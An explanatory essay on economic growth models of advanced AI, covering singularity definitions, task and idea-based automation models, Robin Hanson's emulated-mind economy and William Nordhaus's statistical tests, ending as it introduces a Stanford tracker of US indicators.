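# Detailed economic models of advanced AI and whether they make an economic singularity plausible

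## What an economic singularity is and why the level of detail matters

An economic singularity is a regime in which economic growth keeps accelerating. In the strict mathematical sense, output becomes infinite at a finite date. The term came to economics from computing. As Aghion, Jones and Jones recount in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, I. J. Good and later Vernor Vinge suggested that a machine able to improve itself would quickly surpass human thought, and Ray Kurzweil based a forecast of the future on the idea. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus describes the economic version as a boundary in computing and AI beyond which growth speeds up sharply. Simple models of the whole economy can produce such a boundary or rule it out, and the result often depends on one or two numbers that nobody has measured well.

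### The growth claims

Many people who build AI expect very fast growth from it. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, collected some of the best-known forecasts. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in his essay "Situational Awareness" that the coming decade could see 30 percent a year and beyond. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to reckon with "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year. The US economy now grows by about 2 percent. At the cautious end, the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year over the next few years, as Harford (2025) reports in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*

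Growth rates are hard to judge intuitively because they compound. Moll and Imas suggest first estimating how much richer a country will be in 15 years, then calculating the growth rate needed to get there. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years takes only 4.7 percent growth a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make the country a hundred times as rich as it was at the start.

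| Yearly growth | Whose figure | Time to double | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | US growth today | 35 years | 1.35 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | twice as rich in 15 years | 15 years | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | Amodei, low end | 7.3 years | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 15% | Amodei, high end | 5 years | 8.1 times | 66 times |
| 16.6% | ten times as rich in 15 years | 4.5 years | 10 times | 100 times |
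| 30% | Aschenbrenner | 2.6 years | 51 times | 2,620 times |
| 100% | Douglas | 1 year | 32,768 times | about a billion times |

The table slightly understates the growth that the fast forecasts require, because growth would not jump overnight. If an economy grows at 2 percent a year for the first five years, it must then grow at about 25 percent a year for the next ten to be ten times larger by year 15. Moll and Imas think growth above 10 percent within 10 to 15 years is extremely unlikely and consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They have bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.

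Forecasts of this kind have a short track record. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that information technology would let the US economy grow by more than 3.5 percent a year. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), compared this forecast with data for 2002 to 2024. Although computing improved enormously over those years, growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, as the economy recovered from the pandemic.

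### High growth, accelerating growth and infinite output

A high growth rate alone is not a singularity. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* points out that China, South Korea, Hong Kong and Singapore have all had spells of double-digit growth. They were catching up with richer countries, whose techniques they could adopt. An economy whose growth rate jumped from 2 to 30 percent and stayed there would be transformed within a decade or two, but at that constant rate its output would never become infinite.

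The term "explosive growth" is used loosely. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) counts growth as explosive once world output exceeds its previous peak by 30 percent within a year. More literally, the term means growth whose rate keeps rising. An economy can reach the 30 percent threshold without accelerating any further, and it can also accelerate for decades while its growth rate stays far below 30 percent.

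Accelerating growth can stay finite at every date. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I growth explosion, and it appears in an economy where machines do all the work. Suppose output equals A times K, where K is the stock of machines and A is what each machine produces in a year. If the economy invests a share s of its output, a fraction δ of the machines wears out each year, and A improves at rate g, then output grows at

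g + sA − δ.

If g is 1 percent, s is 25 percent, δ is 5 percent and A starts at 0.3, growth starts at 3.5 percent. It reaches 11 percent once A has doubled, after about 70 years, and 26 percent after A doubles again. The growth rate rises without limit but is finite in every year.

Infinite output at a finite date, which Aghion and colleagues call Type II, needs a stronger feedback. One line is enough to show it:

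dA/dt = a·A^(1+φ)

A now stands for the level of technology and a sets the starting speed. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of technology is a·A^φ. If φ is zero, the growth rate is constant. If φ is negative, growth slows as technology advances. If φ is positive, every advance raises the growth rate, which brings the next advance sooner. The solution is

A(t) = (A₀^(−φ) − φat)^(−1/φ),

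where A₀ is the starting level. The bracket shrinks at a steady pace and reaches zero at the date t* = 1/(φ·a·A₀^φ), where A becomes infinite. With φ at 1, A₀ at 1 and growth of 2 percent to begin with, the rate reaches 4 percent after 25 years, 10 percent after 40 and 100 percent after 49. Infinity arrives in year 50. For most of that time the path looks like a fairly normal economy, so a long stretch of calm data says little about whether φ is above zero.

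*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that nothing physical can become infinite, but that a strong acceleration remains possible. The date t* is best read as the time by which the equation must have stopped describing the economy. How much richer people become before then depends on what runs short first, and the equation includes nothing that could run short.

### Production, tasks and ideas

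A production function is a formula that turns inputs into output. A common one is Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α). For a bakery, Y is bread, K is capital (the ovens) and L is labour (the bakers). If α is one third, doubling both the ovens and the bakers doubles the bread, but doubling only the ovens increases it by just 26 percent. Because of these diminishing returns, saving and building machines cannot drive growth forever by themselves.

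The A in the formula is total factor productivity (TFP), which rises when output grows by more than extra labour and capital can explain. If the bakery rearranges its mornings and gets 2 percent more bread from the same ovens and bakers, its TFP has risen by 2 percent. Factor shares are the fractions of income that go to labour and capital. If the bakery has $300,000 left after paying for flour and spends $200,000 of it on wages, its labour share is two thirds and its capital share is one third. Trammell and Korinek (2023) note in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that in industrial economies both the labour share and the growth rate of output per person have been roughly constant over long periods. Economists call these regularities the Kaldor facts, and any model of automation has to be consistent with them.

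Task models divide the bakery's work into tasks, such as kneading, baking and serving, that either people or machines can perform. Automation means switching a task from people to machines. In the simplest version, which Aghion and colleagues take from the economist Joseph Zeira, α in the formula above measures the importance of the tasks that machines perform. Long-run growth per worker equals the growth of A divided by (1 − α), so if A grows by 1.33 percent a year, raising α from one third to two thirds increases growth from 2 to 4 percent. But machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries, and neither the growth rate nor the capital share has risen as this version implies.

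The resolution depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. It is high for butter and margarine and zero for left and right shoes. If two inputs have equal weight and one increases a thousandfold, output rises about 500-fold when they are perfect substitutes, about 32-fold when σ is 1, and less than twofold when σ is 0.5. In the last case, even a millionfold increase would not double output. When σ is below 1, every input is essential, and an essential task that improves slowly is a weak link that limits total output however good the other tasks become.

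A low σ also produces the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol, in which spending shifts towards whatever is hardest to improve. Suppose people want televisions and haircuts in equal numbers, and each takes an hour of work. A tenfold improvement in making televisions cuts the time to produce one of each from 2 hours to 1.1, so the economy can produce 82 percent more of both. A further tenfold improvement cuts the time to 1.01 hours, a gain of only 9 percent. A haircut still takes an hour, so the share of spending that goes to haircuts has risen from half to 99 percent.

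Aghion and colleagues used this effect to reconcile automation with the Kaldor facts. In one of their simulations, σ is below 1 and machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks people still do each year, so the share of tasks that are automated approaches 100 percent. Growth still settles at a steady rate, and the capital share levels off near one third, so workers keep earning about two thirds of income from an ever smaller set of tasks. This result requires automation to be slow enough relative to investment. If it is too fast, the capital share goes to one and the economy turns into the all-machine case.

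New ideas are the remaining ingredient, and they seem to be getting harder to find. Keeping computer chips improving at a steady pace has taken ever larger research teams, and *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) notes the same pattern of declining returns in agriculture and cancer research. Semi-endogenous growth theory assumes that growth comes from ideas and that each advance makes the next one harder, so TFP growth fades away unless research effort keeps growing. For the US economy, Erdil and Besiroglu use a figure of about 0.32 for the return to research, taken from earlier work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that return, research effort that grows by 3 percent a year sustains TFP growth of about 1 percent a year.

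### The aggregate argument for explosive growth

The argument starts from the observation that an economy that produces more can build more machines but does not produce proportionally more workers. Labour therefore becomes the scarce input. If AI and robots could do everything that workers do, the economy could manufacture labour too.

Trammell and Korinek consider the extreme case in which machines replace people perfectly and output is AK + BL, where K is the stock of machines and L is labour. A is then the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Even if A stays constant, output grows exponentially because machines build more machines, at a rate that depends on A and on the share of output that the economy reinvests. The labour share falls towards zero because the stock of machines keeps growing while the number of people does not. If A also rises, growth accelerates,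 and the number of machines might double in one year and triple in the next.

Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy that spends part of its investment on AI workers and has no technical progress. Growth passes 30 percent a year if one human-equivalent AI worker costs at most $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. They put that cost at about $15,000, based on one estimate that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. A saving rate of 20 percent, which is ordinary for a Western country, is then enough. With a brain estimate ten times higher, the cost is $150,000, and the economy would have to save everything it produced. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that hardware prices have been halving about every two and a half years, so a tenfold gap would close in roughly eight years.

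Ideas add increasing returns. A second identical bakery, with its own ovens and bakers, doubles the bread, and both bakeries can use the same improved recipe. So if an economy doubles its workers, machines and research effort, output more than doubles. Erdil and Besiroglu give the exact condition for growth to accelerate. Let β be the percentage rise in output from 1 percent more of all physical inputs, and add 0.32, the corresponding figure for research effort. Growth accelerates if the sum exceeds 1, so any β above 0.68 is enough. If exact copying works, β is 1 and doubling everything multiplies output by about 2.5.

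In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth can explode even if ideas get harder to find, because a richer economy buys more machines and more automated researchers, and this growing effort can outweigh the rising difficulty. In the one-line equation, technology's growth depends only on its current level, so harder ideas are enough to prevent an explosion, which happens only when φ is positive. Before AI, the feedback from output to research was missing because extra output did not turn into extra people.

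A singularity does not always require full automation. Aghion and colleagues show that with σ equal to 1, an economy in which machines do half the tasks in production and half in research can reach infinite output in finite time, provided that ideas raise output strongly enough. (Trammell found a mistake in the last step of the published proof and supplied a correct proof.) *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) derives a similar threshold, also with σ equal to 1. A singularity is also possible with σ below 1 if automation keeps spreading until no tasks remain for people. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), accumulating data steadily widens the range of work that capital can do, and output becomes unbounded in finite time even though capital and labour may complement each other at any given stage.

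Erdil and Besiroglu also consider a large one-time gain. If machines take over 90 percent of tasks at almost no cost, people keep the other 10 percent, and σ is 0.5, output rises 100-fold. One factor of ten comes from workers moving out of the automated tasks, which gives each remaining task ten times the labour. The other comes from the automated tasks no longer limiting output. Whether this counts as explosive growth depends on how long it takes. A 100-fold rise is 58 percent growth a year if it takes ten years, but under 10 percent a year if it takes fifty.

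Limited natural resources can keep growth from accelerating into a singularity, even if it becomes fast. Trammell and Korinek add land in fixed supply, with a land share of 5 percent and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between land and everything else. If total factor productivity grows by 1 percent a year, automation raises the capital share from 33 to 95 percent and output growth from about 1.5 percent to 20 percent a year, where it stays. If σ were below 1, making land harder to replace with other inputs, the fixed supply of land would eventually stop growth altogether.

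Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, but they warn that the models are being applied well beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them. Aghion and colleagues are more cautious. They argue that an AI might absorb far more existing knowledge than any human researcher, but if good ideas are running out, being better at finding them does not change "what is in the pond." They also contrast computing with power plants, which have improved modestly and face limits from thermodynamics. Computing has become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, but economic growth did not accelerate with it.

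### What the aggregate argument leaves open

The mathematics is sound, so the disagreement is about the inputs. Calculating the 100-fold gain requires the fraction of tasks that machines cannot do cheaply, and Erdil and Besiroglu concede that they have no good information about it. It also requires σ between tasks, but the range they use comes from studies of capital and labour across the whole economy, which measure something else. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, automation raises the capital share while the Baumol effect lowers it, and they wrote that economists didn't know enough to say which effect would be larger. Resolving these uncertainties would require knowing what the particular tasks are, how much of the economy depends on them, and how fast machines are improving at each.

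The aggregate models also leave out firms. They assume that every task goes at once to the cheapest worker or machine, whereas real companies have procedures, managers and unfinished software projects. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, describe a model in which firms at first waste much of a sudden supply of genius-level AI, because their workflows are designed to avoid problems that only a genius could solve. Incentives to do research can also fail. In a variant by Aghion and colleagues, where inventing still needs some human work, innovations come so fast that each one loses its market almost immediately. Human research then earns no return, and growth tapers off.

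Simple models use a single parameter, "machines per machine per year", to represent a whole supply chain of mines, chip factories, power stations and the ships between them. No machine on Earth makes a copy of itself from raw materials. Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000 simulated worker has no robot body, and its price does not rise when everyone tries to buy one. They estimate that all the computing hardware in the world when they wrote could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labour force alone.

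The easiest omission to overlook is buyers' choices between goods, since most of these models have one all-purpose good that people either consume or invest. Moll and Imas stress that double-digit growth requires customers who keep spending heavily on the things AI makes cheap and have the income to do so. Human services may or may not keep a large share of spending. Trammell and Korinek observe that real spending on horses and sailboats never approached zero after engines replaced them, and that theory cannot settle what old-fashioned human work will cost.

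These gaps account for much of the difference between the forecasts. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) attributes the spread of estimates to different assumptions about which tasks AI covers, how strongly tasks depend on one another, how quickly firms adopt AI and reorganise, and whether innovation itself responds. Someone who doubts a 30 percent forecast may therefore accept all its equations but disagree with its assumptions.

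Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, set out nine "Grand Challenges" for economists, of which the first is economic growth and innovation and the last is the transition itself. For a conference in September 2025, they asked economists to assume that AI at the level of human genius exists and to work out the consequences in their own fields, from research laboratories to labour markets. The earlier draft of the agenda, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, is more specific about what to measure. It proposes studying which factors will be the main bottlenecks for output and tracking productivity separately for firms, industries and whole economies. It would also replace the single σ with one set of values for how well AI and robots substitute for people in each category of job, and another for how readily consumers substitute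 among the things those jobs produce.

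## Robin Hanson's economy of emulated minds

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who earlier worked in AI research, made the best-known early attempt to describe a machine-labour economy in detail. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he considered what would happen if people learned to run copies of human minds on computers before they could build human-level AI. He expected the copies to multiply quickly, wages to fall and total wealth to rise. He followed this with a formal growth model in 2001 and a book-length scenario in 2016.

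### The 2001 growth model

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson adds computers to a standard production function:

Y = A·L^α·K^β·M^γ

M stands for ordinary computers and K for all other capital, including education. Ordinary computers complement workers, as a spreadsheet makes an accountant more valuable. Labour L is now the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. Ordinary computers and machine workers have the same price, which keeps falling.

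While computers are expensive, nobody buys machine workers, and wages rise in step with output per person. Eventually a machine doing a human job earns its owner as much as an ordinary computer does. Investors then buy both, and competition ties the wage to what a computer earns. From then on, wages fall as computers get cheaper.

The same switch makes growth jump. In the model, output grows steadily at the rate

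(a + α·n + γ·p) / (1 − β − γ),

where a is the growth of general technology, n is population growth and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, with a at 1 percent and n at 1.5 percent. Computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 35 percent. The top of the fraction is then 2.07 percent and the bottom 0.48, so output grows by 4.3 percent a year.

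When machines take over the work, α falls to zero and γ rises to 0.27. The numerator increases fivefold, because a quarter of production now depends on a technology that improves by 35 percent a year instead of a population that grows by 1.5 percent. The denominator falls to 0.23, because the economy can now turn its output into more labour. Together, these changes raise growth to 45 percent a year.

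| Version of the model | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Before machine workers | 16 years |
| Machines do all the work | 18 months |
| People keep some jobs (α falls only to 0.05) | 27 months |
| Machines do all the work, with α, β and γ a fifth larger | under 6 months |
| Technology improves with experience, α falls to 0.241 | 13 months |
| Technology improves with experience, α falls to 0.24 | no steady rate: growth keeps accelerating |

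If technology improves at a fixed pace, growth jumps once and then stays constant, so there is no singularity. The last two rows come from a variant in which technology improves as the economy gains production experience. In that variant, moving one percentage point of output from human to machine labour is enough to remove the steady state. Hanson kept to the fixed-pace version so that his results would not depend on technology improving with experience.

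He calls his estimates conservative, partly because he assumes that doubling all inputs less than doubles output. But he also assumes that machines never wear out and that factories produce them instantly, which raises his estimates. In a more detailed version of the model, machines take over jobs one by one, and could go from doing a quarter of them to three quarters in four years. But the elasticity of substitution between jobs is 1, so no single job can cap output. With a lower elasticity, the jobs left to people would hold growth back far more than the 27-month figure implies.

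Hanson argued that his result was plausible by projecting from historical growth rates. In his median projection, the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, but 2025 has passed without such a change.

### One technology, many consequences

*The Age of Em* (2016) assumes a specific kind of machine worker, the em (short for emulation), which is a computer model of one person's brain. Engineers would scan the brain and simulate its cells closely enough for the model to respond as the person would. An em has human skills and habits, but anyone with spare hardware can copy it. It can also run faster or slower than a person, at a cost roughly proportional to its speed.

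Hanson assumes that this one technology exists and is cheap, then applies accepted theory to one part of society after another. Where theory doesn't settle a value, he picks the most likely one or the one that is simplest to analyse. He usually assumes competitive markets and light regulation. He also assumes that brains remain poorly understood, so engineers can make only small changes to a copied mind, and that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrive.

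Wages are an example of how Hanson derives his conclusions. A good lawyer is expensive today because talent is rare and training takes years. Once one excellent lawyer exists as an em, a law firm can get another by renting a second computer to run a copy. As long as lawyers earn more than a copy costs, someone gains by making more copies, and the extra supply pushes the wage down. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans*, Hanson says the wage settles at a level that covers the hardware and its running costs, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job.

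Suppose an em's hardware and power cost $2 for each hour of work, training it as a lawyer costs $200,000, and it works 20,000 hours before retiring. A single em must earn $12 an hour to cover these costs. If a thousand copies split the cost of training, it adds one cent an hour for each copy, and the wage can fall to about $2.01, not counting any payment needed to secure competition.

The argument also assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they do not organise to avoid competing with one another, as Hanson states in a passage reprinted on the economics website Econlib. Hanson thinks that about 1,000 scanned people and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds would provide enough competition. Almost all wages would then be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Such wages are "Malthusian", after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that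 wages fall to near subsistence when population can outgrow production.

Several other results follow from the wage formula. A computer costs the same whichever mind runs on it, so employers choose the minds that get the most done per hour, and most wages go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people. Extra pay for talent largely disappears because talented ems are as easy to copy as any others, and firms hire more lawyers relative to janitors than they do now. A copy that runs only for an eight-hour shift and then ends needs a third as much hardware time as an em that also rests for 16 hours, so short-lived copies do most of the work. In *Variations*, a chapter near the end of the book, wages fall as hardware keeps getting cheaper, and the em population grows even faster than the economy.

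People cannot live on such wages, but those who own shares, land or patents could become very rich from the growth of the em economy.

How close wages come to the cost of hardware is harder to settle. In a discussion on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, a reader objected that an em facing deletion would always work for one cent less than its rivals, so the wage should equal the hardware cost, not twice that. Hanson answered that groups of copies must recover what they spend on training and marketing. The groups would bind their members by contract to charge enough, and groups that didn't would go bankrupt. The reader replied that a single copy that broke its contract could undercut all the others. Supply and demand determine which way wages move, but the exact level, which could decide whether ems have any leisure, depends on contract law and computer security in a hypothetical society.

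### Cities and growth

Hanson uses the same approach to predict very large, dense cities. Firms benefit from being near one another, but congestion pushes them apart. Ems avoid most of the congestion because they can meet in virtual reality without moving their hardware. Signal delays still limit how far apart they can be. A person reacts in about a tenth of a second, so an em running at 1,000 times human speed reacts in about a ten-thousandth. Light can travel 15 kilometres and back in that time, so Hanson says such ems must be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet naturally. So much hardware in one place produces a great deal of heat, and he assigns about half the city's volume to cooling pipes.

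In *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, a review for the journal *Futures*, Seth Baum (2017) found some of these extrapolations strained. Hanson cites a press article about Amazon's data centres to support his claim that clustering would still be worthwhile in an em economy. In *Baum on Age of Em*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that economists understand the forces behind city growth well, and that ems would remove one of the main forces against it. That is a good reason to expect clustering, but the share of a city taken up by pipes is an engineering guess.

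Growth speeds up in the book mainly because factories can produce workers as fast as they produce other capital, as in the 2001 model. Hanson estimates the speed separately, in two ways. First, he estimates that today's machine shops and factories take one to three months to produce machines equivalent to their own, according to a passage quoted on Slate Star Codex, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Second, he assumes that the next era will outpace the industrial era by about as much as industry outpaced farming, which gives a doubling time of a week to a month. He settles on a doubling time of one month, which would increase output about 4,000-fold in a year.

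Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, called this the book's "single craziest claim" in a 2016 Econlib review. Hanson had also pointed to 3D printers that make half their own components in about three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in five weeks. Caplan replied that hundreds of bottlenecks slow real growth, from zoning rules to scarce natural resources, and that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate.

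In *Caplan on Age of Em*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that people could have used the same argument to rule out the Industrial Revolution. He argued that obstacles delayed earlier jumps in growth but did not prevent them, and that a city that removed the obstacles first could come to dominate the world. This is a fair answer to the claim that growth cannot accelerate, but it gives little support to the specific figure of one month, since the printer estimate leaves out the supply chain behind the components.

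Hanson's two works also disagree about the speed of growth. Output grows by about 59 percent in a year at the 18-month doubling time of his 2001 model, and about 4,000-fold at the book's monthly doubling. The book's account of wages and cities doesn't help to choose between these rates, and its growth rate, the number that matters most to a singularity, still relies on an aggregate estimate. Even monthly doubling is a constant rate. But Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two, and a series of eras, each much faster than the last, would amount to acceleration in steps.

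### How errors spread

The assumption that the economy doubles every month affects much of the rest of the book. Hanson argues that ems want to finish a career before the economy changes around them, which is one reason he expects them to typically run at about 1,000 times human speed. At that speed, an em experiences 83 years in a month. If output doubled every 18 months instead, an em could fit the same 83 years into one doubling at only 55 times human speed. Two such ems could meet naturally from 270 kilometres apart instead of 15, which would weaken the case for packing ems close together.

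A conclusion that depends on many steps can be unlikely even when each step is probably right. If it needs five independent steps, each 80 percent likely to be right, it has a 33 percent chance of being right. Hanson allows for this uncertainty. According to Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex, he expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30 percent of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and for at least 10 percent overall. Alexander still found the detail excessive. He also checked one of Hanson's examples of successful forecasting, a list of 28 predictions that the engineer John Watkins published in 1900, and judged only eight of them even somewhat correct.

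Many of the book's conclusions could also be wrong for the same reason. Caplan argued that at least 90 percent of the details would be wrong because employers would copy the most docile people they could find and treat them as slaves. Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* recounts that Hanson challenged him to check five random pages, and Caplan judged 80 percent of their content wrong. When Hanson went through Caplan's specific objections, he counted only 63 percent, and half of those came from the single assumption that ems would be literally robot-like.

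Hanson counters that fear and docility do not produce good creative work, and that slaves have rarely been known for high productivity. Alexander expected employers to alter ems until they could think only about their task. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that breaks and wandering thoughts help people notice problems and opportunities. His evidence comes from human workers, whose employers cannot edit their minds or restore them from a backup.

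The assumption of intense competition also supports some of Hanson's policy ideas. He expects ems to adopt prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Baum thought this reflected Hanson's tastes, since Hanson has long promoted such markets. Hanson replied that futurists routinely expect better machines and should expect better institutions too. Competition may well favour better institutions, but that does not show that prediction markets would be the ones to win.

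Hanson's weakest assumption now looks like the one that brain emulation will arrive before other human-level AI. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had advanced in 20 years. They typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability, so he inferred that the rest would take two to four centuries, as he told io9. Alexander objected that Hanson had set aside formal surveys that gave much earlier dates, yet accepted a forecast of about a century for emulation without asking neuroscientists. AI built without brain scans has since advanced far faster than Hanson estimated, and nobody has emulated a human brain.

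### Results that do not need emulation

The wage argument requires workers that are cheap to copy, but they don't have to be emulations. Hanson's 2001 paper mentions brain uploading only as one possible route to machine intelligence. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* reaches a similar conclusion for any AI that can fully replace human labour. If the number of AI workers grows much faster than other capital, each additional worker adds less to output and wages fall, unless better technology makes up the difference. Ordinary software can also spread the cost of training over many copies, and the central growth mechanism, in which factories produce labour, works for it too.

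Other results depend on the workers having human minds. These include their need for rest, their careers and retirement, their families and religions, and the dominance of copies of 1,000 exceptional people. An em also needs enough hardware to simulate a brain, so its cost falls mainly as computing gets cheaper. Engineers can redesign other AI systems to do the same work with less computing, which could push the lower limit on wages below that of an economy of ems.

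Emulation also makes full automation much easier to assume. A faithful copy of a person can do every mental task the person could, so unlike AI that learns some tasks before others, it leaves no gaps in mental work for people to fill.

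## Nordhaus's tests for a singularity and what the indicators show

Hanson assumed that machines can replace workers and worked out what would follow. William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate at Yale University, instead asked how national statistics would look if an economy were heading for a singularity, and checked whether US statistics look that way. He circulated his paper in 2015, revised it in 2017, and published the final version in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021. Economists at Stanford now update some of his tests every month.

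### Information and everything else

Nordhaus divides the economy into information, which improves very quickly, and conventional inputs and products, such as labour, energy and food. The cost of a standard computation fell by 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014. But people still need food, and firms still need labour and materials. Progress in computing therefore speeds up the whole economy only if information can easily replace conventional products in what people buy or conventional inputs in how firms produce.

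The demand side comes first. Suppose an economy makes only information and handicrafts, and productivity grows at rate h₁ in information and at the slower rate h₂ in handicrafts. Information becomes relatively cheaper, and the ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts changes at the rate

(σ − 1)·(h₁ − h₂),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two products. If σ is below 1, the Baumol effect shifts spending towards handicrafts, and growth sinks towards their slow rate. If σ is above 1, information takes over spending and growth climbs towards h₁.

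With σ at 1.25, h₁ at 10 percent and h₂ at zero, the ratio rises by 2.5 percent a year. An industry with 2 percent of spending, roughly the share of computers in 2000, would take a decade to reach 2.6 percent and about 155 years to reach half. Growth could never exceed 10 percent a year. Nordhaus still counted this as a possible singularity in the 2015 version, but in the 2017 revision he used the word only for the supply side, where growth has no upper limit.

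To find out which case applies, he compared price changes with spending changes across up to 89 categories of US consumption since 1929. On average, categories that became relatively cheaper took a slightly smaller share of spending, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. From 1990 to 2013 they took a larger share, but this result could have been due to chance. The economist John Quiggin raises the same question about today's AI boom in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026). He observes that for decades the elasticity of demand for computation has been so close to 1 that information technology's share of the economy has barely changed.

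On the supply side, firms combine labour with effective capital, A·K, where K is the stock of information capital and A is its quality. With s and δ again standing for the rates of reinvestment and wear, output Y grows at

α·(g + s·Y/K − δ) + (1 − α)·n,

where g is the growth rate of A, n is the growth rate of labour and α is capital's share of income. The formula is a weighted average of the fast growth of effective capital and the slow growth of labour, and σ, now between capital and labour, determines what happens to the weights.

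If σ is below 1, α falls to zero and output per person eventually stops growing. If σ is exactly 1, α stays constant and output per person grows at g·α/(1 − α), which is 5 percent a year when α is one third and g is 10 percent. If σ is above 1, α approaches 1 and the economy turns into the all-machine case, a Type I explosion in which the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date.

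Values of σ slightly above and slightly below 1 soon lead to very different economies. If capital initially earns a third of income and effective capital per worker increases a thousandfold, then with σ at 1.25, output per worker rises about 32-fold and capital's share doubles to two thirds. With σ at 0.8, output per worker rises only 3.6-fold and capital's share falls to 8 percent. Even unlimited capital would then raise output per worker only about fivefold in total.

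In Nordhaus's simulation with σ at 1.25 and g at 10 percent, growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are growing by 200 percent a year, although workers' share of income falls towards zero. Wages fell in Hanson's model because machines could replace people completely. At a σ of 1.25, capital is an imperfect replacement, so more and better capital still makes each worker more productive.

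### The six tests

An economy on this path would show it in several statistics. The 2017 revision uses six tests, all with US data.

| What a singularity would bring | Data | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour above 1 | Earlier studies; non-farm business, 1948–2014 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | TFP by decade, 1890–2014 | Peak in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
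| Rising capital share | National income, 1948–2015 | Up by nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Private capital and business output, 1960–2012 | Ratio of capital to output fell slowly | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Private fixed assets, 1960–2012 | Software rose from zero to 1.6%, information-processing equipment from 1.8% to 3.7% | Positive |
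| Productivity gains that official figures miss | TFP by industry, 1987–2014 | No general acceleration outside computing | Negative |

For these tests, Nordhaus defined the singularity as growth above 20 percent a year, which his simulation reaches when capital's share of income is about 80 percent. If the linear trend since 2000 continued, the US capital share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would need more than a century to dominate the capital stock. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

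The elasticity, σ, matters most, but the evidence on it is the least conclusive. Nordhaus estimated σ at 1.08 for 1948 to 2014 when he assumed that technical progress helps capital and labour equally, and at 0.66 when he let progress steadily favour one of them. The lower estimate fits his growth model better, because progress favours capital in that model, and an elasticity that low would rule out a singularity for as long as it lasted. But after a correction for errors that persist from year to year, neither estimate differs clearly from 1.

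Past estimates of σ also come from data on machines that needed people to run them. Nordhaus points out that cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while cutting it from one to none makes output per pilot infinite. If AI removes the need for people in many jobs, σ could rise well above anything in the historical data.

The two positive results are weaker than they look. Nordhaus notes that part of the rise in capital's share may come from housing or measurement errors, which have nothing to do with computers. The projections to 2100 and beyond extend a linear trend, but the model predicts a curve.

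Nordhaus tested for missing productivity gains indirectly. If statisticians overlook how much better an airline's computers have become, the airline seems to produce more from the same inputs, and the missing progress appears in the airline's TFP. He found no broad acceleration in TFP. The method cannot detect errors in the information technology that households buy directly, which was about 23 percent of spending on information technology, or 2.5 percent of GDP. If the statistics understated progress in those products by 10 percent a year, which he took as an upper bound, they would understate growth in the whole economy by 0.25 percentage points a year. (The 2017 revision gives 0.025 points, an arithmetical slip.) A quarter of a point is substantial when TFP is growing by 1 percent a year, but it could not hide growth of 20 percent.

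### The Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) presents the Transformation Tracker, a set of 12 US indicators that the lab updates monthly. The tracker is meant to detect an AI-driven transformation at least as large as the Industrial Revolution and much faster. The lab kept three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital.

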